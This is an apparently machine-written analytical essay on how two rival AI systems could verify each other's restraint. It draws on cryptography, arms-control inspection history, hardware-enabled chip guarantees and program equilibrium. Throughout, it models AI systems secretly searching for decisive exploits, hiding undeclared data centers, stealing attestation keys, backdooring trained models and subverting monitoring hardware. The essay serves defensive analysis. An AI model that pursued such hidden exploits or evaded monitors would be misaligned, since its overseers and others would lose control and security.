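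Beliefs about which problems are hard to solve can turn out to be wrong. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Researchers then used the refutation to design slightly faster attacks on some lattice problems.

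### What AI broke in 2026

AI systems found many new attacks in 2026, but none that is known to break a widely used cipher in practice.

| Scheme | What AI found | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, a proposed digital signature | A way to recover the smallest version's keys in 2<sup>38</sup> steps, down from 2<sup>64</sup> | Larger keys, though at half their expected strength |
| AES with 128-bit keys | An attack on 7 of the 10 rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones | The full cipher |
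| LEA, a cipher for small devices | A way to recover the key from 13 of the 24 rounds in under an hour | The full cipher |
| Serpent, another cipher | A practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds | The full cipher |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standards based on structured lattices | A quantum attack that matters only for far larger lattices | The versions in use |
| Schemes in use that nobody has named | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics | US standards designed to resist quantum computers |

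HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, by discovering a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers withdrew it (Birch, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, 2026). Green notes that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Other schemes that few people have studied may have similar weaknesses.

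The AES attack is much less alarming because it still requires about 2<sup>89</sup> operations, and the attacker must first get B to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages.

In November, Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption faster. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM, a standard built on such lattices, now protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards use lattices with a size parameter of 256, 512 or 1,024, far too small for the attack to help. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that using the attack to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take well over 2<sup>1000</sup>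 operations on a quantum computer.

The attack matters because it reduces the benefit of making such lattices larger. If an attack takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 squares the attacker's work. If it takes *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> steps, with the logarithm in base 2, the work rises only from 2<sup>100</sup> to 2<sup>121</sup>. The work the new attack requires grows in roughly the second way, but from a vastly higher starting level. ML-KEM and ML-DSA get their extra security by combining more lattice components of a fixed size instead, so this slower growth doesn't apply to them directly. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure.

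The most worrying discovery has the fewest public details. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat, did not affect the new US standards and were unrelated to the lattice attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that nobody has revealed which schemes are affected, or whether the discoveries break or only weaken them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to the new standards faster.

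Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government what they had found. If A made a similar discovery about B's ciphers, it could keep quiet and read B's messages for years, including old ones it had recorded. It might also forge B's commands, which could be part of a decisive exploit. But two companies made their discoveries independently, so B might also discover A's secret if it searched equally hard.

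B can also avoid relying on a single scheme. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that operators can replace a broken scheme quickly. If each of two schemes had an independent 1 percent chance of being broken in a given year, the chance of both being broken that year would be 1 in 10,000.

### Tools that rivals can use on each other

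Encryption mainly keeps outsiders out, but other cryptographic tools help two parties who distrust each other. *Scaling Trust* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, proposes that AI agents use such tools to make agreements without an intermediary. ARIA acknowledges that the tools aren't yet practical for many purposes. Secure hardware can already do similar things, but with weaker guarantees.

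A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. Suppose A and B want to reveal their bids for a power plant at the same time. A combines its bid with a long random number and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. A sends B the fingerprint, from which B can't work out the bid. After B announces its bid, A reveals its bid and the random number, and B checks that they produce the same fingerprint. A can't substitute another bid unless it can find a second input with that fingerprint. The commitment proves that A chose its bid beforehand, but it doesn't bind A to pay or to do anything else later.

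A zero-knowledge proof convinces B that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose A claims it can color a map with three colors so that no neighboring regions match, and wants to keep the coloring secret. A randomly swaps the colors, for example turning all the red regions blue, and commits to the color of each region. B picks two neighboring regions, and A reveals the colors it committed to for them. B sees that the two colors differ, but because A shuffled the colors, B learns nothing about the rest of the map. They then repeat the process with a new shuffle.

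If the map has 100 borders and A is lying, at least one border has the same color on both sides, so B has at least a 1 percent chance of catching A in each round. After 2,000 rounds, a lying A has at most about a 1 in 500 million chance of escaping. The same method works for any statement with a reasonably short proof, because computer scientists can translate such statements into coloring problems on networks of points. Practical systems use faster methods. A could prove, for instance, that a particular program produced a certain result from data A had committed to earlier.

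Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve a bargaining problem described earlier, in which A couldn't prove that it had an exploit without helping B find the flaw. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar and colleagues proved in zero knowledge that they knew how to trigger real flaws in old versions of widely used software, including the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. A could do the same to show that it deserves a larger share of the energy. B would still learn which program had the flaw, and might switch that program off or search it much harder. The proof also wouldn't stop A from using the exploit after B had given it the larger share.

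Secure joint computation lets A and B calculate something from their private data without showing it to each other. Suppose A needs 300 units of energy and B needs 450, and they use arithmetic that wraps around from 999 to 0. A splits 300 into two random-looking shares, 871 and 429, and gives B the second. B splits 450 into 620 and 830 and gives A the first. A adds the two shares it now holds and gets 491, while B gets 259. These add up to 750, the correct total. Neither of the shares they exchanged reveals anything by itself.

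The total does reveal B's number, because A can subtract its own 300. The parties could instead compute only whether the total exceeds the 700 units available. That takes multiplication as well as addition, which requires more messages and more cryptography, but the same approach can carry out any calculation. One party may still get the answer first and quit before the other gets it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't even flip a perfectly fair coin by exchanging messages if either may stop early.

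A and B could use joint computation to compare their lists of flaws in an operating system they share. They would learn which flaws both had found and could fix those without revealing the rest. The number of shared flaws alone would help them estimate how many remain. But A could leave its best exploit off its list. The protocol guarantees a correct calculation on the lists the parties enter, but it can't verify that those lists are complete.

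### The system that A doesn't mention

None of these tools can show that A has no second, hidden AI system. Suppose A runs one data center exactly as agreed and has another that sends B nothing. B receives the same messages as it would if the hidden data center didn't exist. Since B can base its conclusion only on those messages, no protocol can distinguish the two cases.

The same problem limits ARIA's proposal that agents could prove they had deleted shared data. A can prove that it erased one copy, but ordinary data can be copied without leaving a trace. B would need hardware that had prevented copying from the moment A received the data.

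Suppose A and B are rival AI systems. If B had a complete list of A's chips, A could use cryptography to account for what each one had computed. To compile that list, B would need evidence about the physical world from sources such as satellite images, sales records and inspections. Inspectors also need evidence about the physical world when they use zero-knowledge methods on warheads or data centers.

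## Checking a rival's compliance without exposing oneself

Arms-control inspectors have had to worry about undeclared weapons for decades, and they have never aimed for certainty. George Shultz, then the US Secretary of State, testified in 1988 that there is "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Harack, Trager and colleagues quote him in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study of how states could monitor agreements about AI.

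A and B have a harder version of the same problem. B can put a meter on a power line to check that A takes only its share of the energy, but no meter shows whether A is looking for flaws in B's software.

### Detection in time to respond

Shultz was defending the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, said its inspections had to reveal any militarily significant Soviet violation soon enough for the United States to respond and deny the Soviet Union any benefit. One hidden missile would make little difference to a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. A hundred might, but building them would take years and involve factories, trucks and crews that somebody would likely notice.

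How soon is soon enough depends on how fast the cheater can work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model secret arming with two probabilities. In each period the cheater's program succeeds with probability *λ*, and if it doesn't, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. If detection ends the program, the chance that the cheater gets its weapon before anyone catches it is

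*λ* / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)*τ*).

Suppose a missile program takes five years on average, so *λ* is 1/60 a month, and inspectors have a 10 percent chance of noticing it each month. The cheater then succeeds about 14 percent of the time. Now suppose A is searching for a decisive exploit and has an even chance of finding one in any month. Against the same inspectors, A succeeds 91 percent of the time. Even if inspectors caught every unfinished search at the end of the month, A would have a 50 percent chance. To meet Nitze's standard, B would have to check much more often than once a month or slow A down.

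### Missiles with inspectors, germs without

The INF Treaty, signed in 1987, covered ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, 2,692 in all. For 13 years, American inspectors stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk also checked what left it.

The START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons without banning them, so inspectors had to count them. New START, signed in 2010, provided for 18 on-site inspections and two data exchanges a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, while covers hid the warheads' design.

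The INF Treaty failed after its inspections had ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. American intelligence had detected the missile without inspectors, but detection didn't bring Russia back into compliance.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its germ-weapons program, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin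 admitted to the program in 1992.

The lack of inspections was more reasonable than it looks by Nitze's standard. Harack and colleagues report that the great powers accepted it partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They could retaliate with nuclear weapons whatever a rival did with biological ones. B could likewise tolerate undetected cheating if it had a means of retaliation that A's exploits couldn't reach. Otherwise, it needs inspections closer to those at Votkinsk, but ones that work faster.

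### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), this left American and Russian nuclear arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades, and no negotiations on new limits were under way.

Monitoring under New START had broken down long before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would still respect the treaty's central limits. In September 2025, Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits for another year. Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, then told an interviewer the following January that if the treaty expired,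 it expired. NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, warned that without the exchange of information, each side would be more inclined to plan for the worst.

Six months after the expiry, the two countries were still not discussing arms control, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On November 19 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and they set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

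Good monitoring can reassure parties that want an agreement, but it can't make them want one. New START collapsed because Russia stopped the inspections over an unrelated war and the United States wanted a different treaty, not because one side secretly built hundreds of missiles.

### When an inspection helps the inspector attack

Coe and Vaynman think fear of cheating only partly explains why states so rarely limit their weapons, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. States refuse such inspections because the inspectors would also learn how to attack them. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the agreement.

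Suppose B has a 10 percent chance of defeating A, and each 10 percent of A's computers that B inspects raises that chance by 5 percentage points by showing B where A is weak. If B would attack at anything above 40 percent, A can safely let B inspect up to 60 percent of its computers. If B has to inspect 80 percent to deter A from cheating, they can't make a deal. But if each 10 percent inspected added only 2 points, A could let B inspect everything and B's chance would still be 30 percent.

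Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States therefore never got the evidence that would have reassured it, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have revealed how weak its forces were. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's cooperation.

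Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, even over a weapon that was quick to build and decisive. With perfect monitoring, B would learn of A's cheating immediately and be no worse off than without a deal. A deal would also save both sides the cost of an arms race.

Monitoring is most dangerous to the monitored party when the weapon is knowledge of a flaw. Inspectors can count missiles without acquiring them, but if system B's inspectors read rival system A's list of exploits, B has a copy of every one. If A and B run the same operating system, some of those exploits will also work against A. Even if A has no exploits, B's inspectors have to search A's machines to confirm it, and they may find flaws that A has missed.

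A can't avoid exposing itself by letting B watch from a distance. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyberweapons of similar power, because ships are large and look different from civilian vessels. Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements against creating cyberweapons infeasible, because states can develop and stockpile them in secret.

### Testing a warhead without looking at it

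Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. A future treaty might require a country to dismantle 1,000 warheads, and the inspectors would need to know that the objects going into the workshop were real. But measurements good enough to identify a warhead would also reveal its design.

The usual answer is an information barrier, a machine that measures the warhead, analyzes the data internally and shows only a green or a red light. The host has to be sure the machine doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure the host hasn't rigged it to show green, a reasonable worry since the host usually keeps the machine between inspections. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) note in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that nobody has found it easy to build a machine that both sides trust.

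In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed verifying warheads without ever measuring the secret information. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs and illustrated it with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold equally many marbles without revealing how many. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks that nine of the pairs match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he never saw how many marbles were already in the buckets. In simulated warhead inspections, the method could detect when 800 grams of plutonium were missing.

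*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) describes a way to compare each warhead with a reference warhead that the inspector believes is real, for instance because the inspector chose it from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and hits a set of detectors behind it.

1. The two sides agree on a total, say 1,000 counts per detector, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in the way.
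2. The host knows that a real warhead lets 300 counts through to a certain detector, so it secretly preloads that detector with 700. It does the same for every other detector, using the right number for each.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
4. The beam runs. Behind a real warhead, every detector ends up at about 1,000, so the inspector sees a blank picture. If a fake lets 500 counts through to the first detector, that detector shows 1,200.

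A dishonest host could preload one set of detectors to match the fake, with 500 counts in the first detector. But half the time the inspector will put that set behind the reference warhead, where the first detector will show 800. The host's chance of going undetected through five such rounds is 1 in 32. The inspector also learns nothing from the random variation in the counts, because 700 preloaded counts plus 300 new ones vary just as much as 1,000 counts from an empty beam.

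Philippe and colleagues tested the method on arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes, without using nuclear material. Their detectors contained a liquid in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to tamper with. With a matching object, the seven detectors showed only random variation around the agreed total. Three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth, in which one aluminum cube had replaced a steel one, gave a result that chance would produce about 1.3 percent of the time, so it would need more testing.

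The warhead test shows that monitoring doesn't always have to reveal secrets, but it solves a problem that gives A and B little trouble, since they can already check whether two programs are identical by comparing fingerprints. The test can't find a warhead that the host has hidden in a cave, and there is no reference object for "a computer with no exploit on it".

### What monitors could learn from a data center

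Computing hardware is easier to monitor than software because chips are physical objects and only a few factories make the best ones. Harack and colleagues therefore base their proposals on monitoring hardware. They also make assumptions that make their task harder: developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms may quickly reduce the number of chips needed, armies and spies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too.

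| Agreement | Could states monitor it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting AI emergencies and responding | No | Maybe |
| Rules for computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Rules for AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

To monitor A's data center, the two sides would first inspect its hardware, then keep watching it for tampering. As A's chips worked, they would produce cryptographic commitments, the digital sealed envelopes described earlier, to all the code and data they used. A and B would also jointly build a neutral data center that neither could look inside once it was running. A would send its real code and data there in encrypted form. The neutral center would confirm that they matched the commitments, run B's tests on them, and tell B only whether A had kept the rules.

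The commitments could come from the AI chips or from new monitoring devices on the cables between them. Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps data secret while a program uses it and provides attestation, or signed evidence of which program is running. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install the cable devices in as little as several months, though nobody knows what a large installation would cost. Adding new monitoring features to the AI chips themselves would take several years, and the result would be hard to trust because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The cable devices can use older, simpler chips, which the two sides could manufacture together.

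Full monitoring would take at least a year to prepare, and perhaps a few years. Harack and colleagues stress that none of it will happen without political will. They also present the sceptics' pessimistic reading of history, in which states have never significantly restrained an important military technology for which they had no substitute. States gave up germ and chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones.

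The neutral data center would also be a very valuable target. If A finds a flaw in it, A gets the code and data of B's most important systems, which the inspections were supposed to keep secret.

### Guarantees built into the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching the monitor to each chip. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second, simpler chip, called a guarantee processor, which everything going in or out must pass through. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the AI chip's secret keys and might destroy the chip. The guarantee processors could combine their records into a single signed statement, for example that A trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model.

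These devices could also enforce rules. They might block a very large training job unless both A and B had approved it, or stop working unless they received an approved update every three months. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when such an agreement would be stable. Let cooperation be worth 1 to each side and winning an AI race be worth *u*. Let *r* be the chance that a race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and let *p* be the chance that whoever cheats first wins the race if there is no disaster. Losing is worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

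*u*(1 − *r*)*p* < 1.

With *u* at 1.5 and *r* at 10 percent, *p* has to be below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would keep it well under that, since a rival who noticed the cheating quickly would join the race almost level. By the same formula, cheating never pays if *r* is above 1 − 1/*u*, which here is one third. (They print this limit as 1/*u*, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

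The result depends heavily on *u*, as they acknowledge. In the earlier threshold model, victory was worth 50 and peace 20, which makes *u* 2.5 and lowers the limit on *p* to 0.44. If victory is worth 1,000, the limit is about 0.02. Like Katzke and Futerman's argument, this suits a race to build better AI more than it suits an attack. If A cheats by finding a decisive exploit and using it the same day, *p* is close to 1.

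### What B could monitor instead of exploits

No inspection regime could count exploits the way New START's inspectors counted warheads. A missile is large, takes years to build and can be in only one place, whereas an AI system can copy an exploit with no effort, hide it on a memory card and use it within seconds of deciding to.

B could monitor the computing power that its rival, A, uses. If B knows that A owns a million chips and can account for the work of 990,000, then A has at most 10,000 for secret work, assuming it has no secret chip factory. That would strongly limit secret training. If a much better model needs 100,000 chips for three months, training it on 10,000 would take about two and a half years, though better algorithms could shorten that.

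Monitoring chip use would be a weak limit on searching for flaws. The automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million. If an hour on one chip costs $2, that pays for 600,000 chip-hours, or two and a half days on 10,000 chips. B can't rely on monitors to notice a search of that size.

But monitoring could still help by keeping A's secret search much smaller than the open search. Suppose A and B agree to search the software they share on monitored machines, using a program that sends every flaw it finds to both of them. If flaws are sparse, A is then unlikely to know of one that the open search missed, as in the earlier example where B searched far more thoroughly than A. This can make B safer even if the monitoring never detects an exploit, but it doesn't protect software that only B uses.

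Monitoring could also reduce the danger when A trains a better model first. Guarantee processors would let A put its new model on sealed chips in B's data center, where B could use it privately but couldn't copy or change it. Petrie and colleagues suggest such an arrangement to keep a leading state from threatening the balance of power. B could have the model search B's software for flaws before A was allowed to use the model for anything else. But A might have trained the model to overlook certain flaws, and B has no reliable way to detect such a backdoor, so B should also search with its own models.

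Even the location of A's chips may be a military secret, because B could bomb them. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing chips and their monitoring devices in movable containers. A could take these to undisclosed places, and B would still know what the chips were doing.

### Whether the monitoring equipment needs a proof

A flaw in the monitoring equipment could leave B worse off than if there were no monitoring. The same device would sit on nearly every important chip that A and B own, so one exploit might work on all of them. Aarne and Petrie consider this the main danger of devices that enforce rules. If A found a software flaw that let it remove the limits on its own chips, B's chips would still be limited, and A could pull ahead very quickly.

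The three-month updates create another danger. Suppose every update needs approval from both A and B. Once A has freed its own chips, it can shut down all of B's by refusing to approve the next update, so the agreement itself would give A a decisive exploit. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a single party extend the life of the current version, which would keep B's chips running. But A could then agree to stricter rules and secretly keep some chips on the old ones.

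Formal proof suits one part of this equipment, the guarantee processor, unusually well. Its design and software can be small, public and new, so engineers can develop them with a proof in mind. Aarne and Petrie mention the formally verified kernel seL4 as a possible component. They think proof is much less useful for the enclosure, because engineers understand physical defenses less well than software.

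Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices, as B could with ordinary chips, and would probably detect widespread sabotage. But one sabotaged device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and inspectors who checked one in every 1,000 devices would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

Alternatively, A and B could each supply a guarantee processor for every chip, and the chip would run only when the two processors agreed. Neither side could then cheat by hiding a backdoor in its own processor. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, the cost might rise from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. However, A could freeze B's chips by making its own processors disagree on purpose, so this design protects better against secret cheating than against sabotage.

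B can avoid the worst of these dangers by accepting equipment that can only monitor. A device on a network cable could send fingerprints out through a one-way link that lets nothing in. B could recompute each fingerprint before it left, which would leave A little room to smuggle out B's secrets through a device A had built. If the device failed, it might miss a violation, but it couldn't switch off a data center. B would still want a proof that the device leaked nothing, and would have to respond to violations itself. Equipment that can stop B's chips needs much stronger assurance. B would be unwise to install it without a proof of its software and some independent way to keep B's most important machines running.

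## Proving that a rival will not attack

B can learn what A has done so far by monitoring it, but B also needs to know what A will do next. If B could prove that A will never attack, B's own flaws would matter much less, because A would not exploit them.

A proof of restraint is about A's system and shows that A won't try to attack B, whereas a proof of security is about B's system and shows that nothing A does can break it. Restraint would cover weaknesses that B could never rule out by proof, such as a technician who takes bribes, because A would never offer one. But it would protect B only from A, and a third system, C, could still exploit every flaw B has.

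People can't prove their intentions to one another. Programs might be able to, because one program can read another's code.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B face a prisoner's dilemma in which each decides once whether to attack. If both hold back, each gets 2, and if both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the victim gets 0. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by attacking, and the same is true for B. Both therefore attack, although each would do better if both held back. As with Fearon's gunslingers, repeating the game doesn't help if the victim doesn't survive the first round.

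In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had the players submit programs that could read each other's text. Both might submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, attack." Each then gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program attacks and A gets at most 1. The pair is a program equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by submitting a different program. The punishment comes in the same round as the betrayal, so B doesn't have to survive an attack before responding to it.

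Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, programs like this can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. Peace fails this condition if A already has a decisive exploit that B can't stop, because A can then secure victory whatever program B submits. In the earlier threshold model, victory is worth 50 to A and peace only 20. A and B therefore have to exchange programs before either finds a decisive exploit, and the programs have to stay in force afterward.

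Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. Adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs attack each other, and rivals who built their systems separately would never have identical code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that run their opponents instead of comparing text. If both programs always did this, A would simulate B simulating A, and so on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that occasionally cooperates without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates how its opponent acts against it and copies that action. If it skips the simulation 1 percent of the time, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. But it also cooperates 1 percent of the time with an opponent that always attacks, which is a serious risk if one attack can be decisive.

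### How two programs can prove their way to peace

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced simulation with proof. Its program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will hold back against it. If it finds one, it holds back, and otherwise it attacks. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never holds back against an attacker.

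Two FairBots hold back from attacking each other, even though each holds back only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem is that if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if □*Z*, then *Z*", where □*Z* means "there is a proof of *Z*", it can also prove *Z*.

Let *X* be "A holds back" and *Y* be "B holds back", where A and B both run FairBot.

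1. A's code makes it hold back if there is a proof that B will, so if □*Y*, then *X*.
2. B's code has the same rule, so if □*X*, then *Y*.
3. Any proof of "*X* and *Y*" yields a proof of *X* and a proof of *Y*.
4. Therefore, if there is a proof of "*X* and *Y*", both *X* and *Y* are true.
5. Peano arithmetic can prove step 4, since it follows from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove "*X* and *Y*".
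6. Each program finds a proof that the other will hold back, so both do.

Step 5 relies on Löb's theorem, a surprising result. Its proof uses Gödel's method of self-reference to build a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if □*S*, then *Z*", where *Z* is "both hold back". If *S* has a proof, then so does "if □*S*, then *Z*". □*S* also has a proof, because checking a proof of *S* is itself a proof that one exists. Together these give a proof of *Z*, so *Z* is true by step 4. So if *S* has a proof, then *Z* is true. That statement is equivalent to *S*, so the argument has just proved *S*. Since *S* has a proof, *Z* follows.

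The wording of the rule greatly affects the outcome. Suppose each program attacks if it can prove that the other will attack, and otherwise holds back. The same six steps, with "attacks" in place of "holds back", show that two such programs attack each other, even though this rule sounds more peaceful than FairBot's because it allows an attack only on proof of danger.

FairBots can cooperate even if their designers used different programming languages or, within limits, different axioms. Neither owner gains by switching to a program that attacks, because the other owner's FairBot would then attack too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

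FairBot also holds back against a program that never attacks anyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a wasted opportunity, so they designed PrudentBot, which holds back only if it can also prove that its opponent would attack a program that always attacks. PrudentBot holds back against itself and FairBot, but attacks the program that never attacks. If A might resemble PrudentBot, B should prove that it will hold back if A does, rather than prove that it will never attack.

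FairBot's search has no limit, so no computer could run it. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a similar result for programs that consider only proofs of up to *k* characters. Two such programs cooperate once *k* is large enough, because the length of the proof they need grows roughly with the number of digits in *k*. Raising *k* from a million to a trillion only about doubles the number of digits, so the proof eventually fits within the limit. The two programs can be different, as long as each is certain to cooperate when there is a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, and each searches further when the other's code is longer. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about two such programs, and none reasoned correctly at first.

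Critch doesn't calculate how large *k* must be. A blind search could be hopeless, since there are about 10<sup>1,699</sup> strings of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 50 symbols. The programs could reach peace quickly by trying the expected proof first, but against an uncooperative opponent they would still have to check every other candidate proof.

### Whether A is running the code it showed

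Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup, and they don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in this way. In Tennenholtz's version, one shared computer runs both programs, so neither player can show one program and run another. A and B lack this safeguard because they run their own machines.

Attestation, the signed evidence of which program a machine is running, could help. It usually works like this:

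1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip and certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When A's machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program it loads.
3. B sends a new random number. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number together, so A can't reuse an old answer.
4. B checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the program A showed it.

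B no longer has to take A's word for what is running, but it has to trust the chip, the manufacturer and the secrecy of the key. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Anyone with such a key can run one program and sign the fingerprint of another. A would be well placed to steal a key, because it owns the machine and can examine it in a laboratory for years. Attestation also describes the program only as it was when it loaded, so the fingerprint stays the same if someone later takes over the program through a flaw in its code.

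### Updates, successors and accomplices

A will have reason to improve its software, and any update could remove its restraint. B could request a new attestation every hour, but A might need only a few minutes to use a decisive exploit. It would be safer if A's chips loaded only programs that came with a proof of restraint.

A might also build a more capable successor. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each AI system may help build a successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee, including this rule. They expect this to be extremely difficult. The rule could also prevent people from correcting a system's mistakes, or lock in badly chosen principles.

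Another difficulty arises if A approves any successor that acts only after proving an action safe. To rely on this rule, A would have to prove that everything its successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem implies that A can do this only if the axioms are inconsistent. A could avoid the problem by keeping one small proven shell and replacing only the network inside it.

A's restraint would also do little to protect B if A had an unrestrained copy of itself in a hidden data center. Neither attestation nor cryptography can rule that out, so B would still have to keep track of A's chips.

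A could also harm B without attacking it directly, by describing B's flaw to an ally or designing a weapon for A's owners to use. A's specification would therefore have to restrict what A tells others. But a ban on discussing flaws would also stop A from helping B by publishing them with a patch.

### Why trained networks don't fit

The proof about two FairBots starts from a rule that anyone can read in A's code, that A holds back if there is a proof that B will hold back. A trained network has weights instead of a readable rule, and nobody knows how to prove from the weights that the network would follow FairBot's rule in every situation. The network could also contain a backdoor that no practical test can find, even on a full copy of the network.

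The game also reduces A's behavior to one choice, whereas a real system takes millions of actions, and someone has to specify which of them count as attacks. The rule "Never send B a message that exploits a flaw" would be hard to check, because such a message may look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know about the flaw.

A's engineers could put the network inside a proven shell that follows FairBot's rule. To block attacks it can't recognize, the shell might let A send B only short messages in an approved format. But B could install the same filter on its own side without trusting A. A's shell would add more protection where B has no filter, for example by controlling A's weapons or its contact with B's employees.

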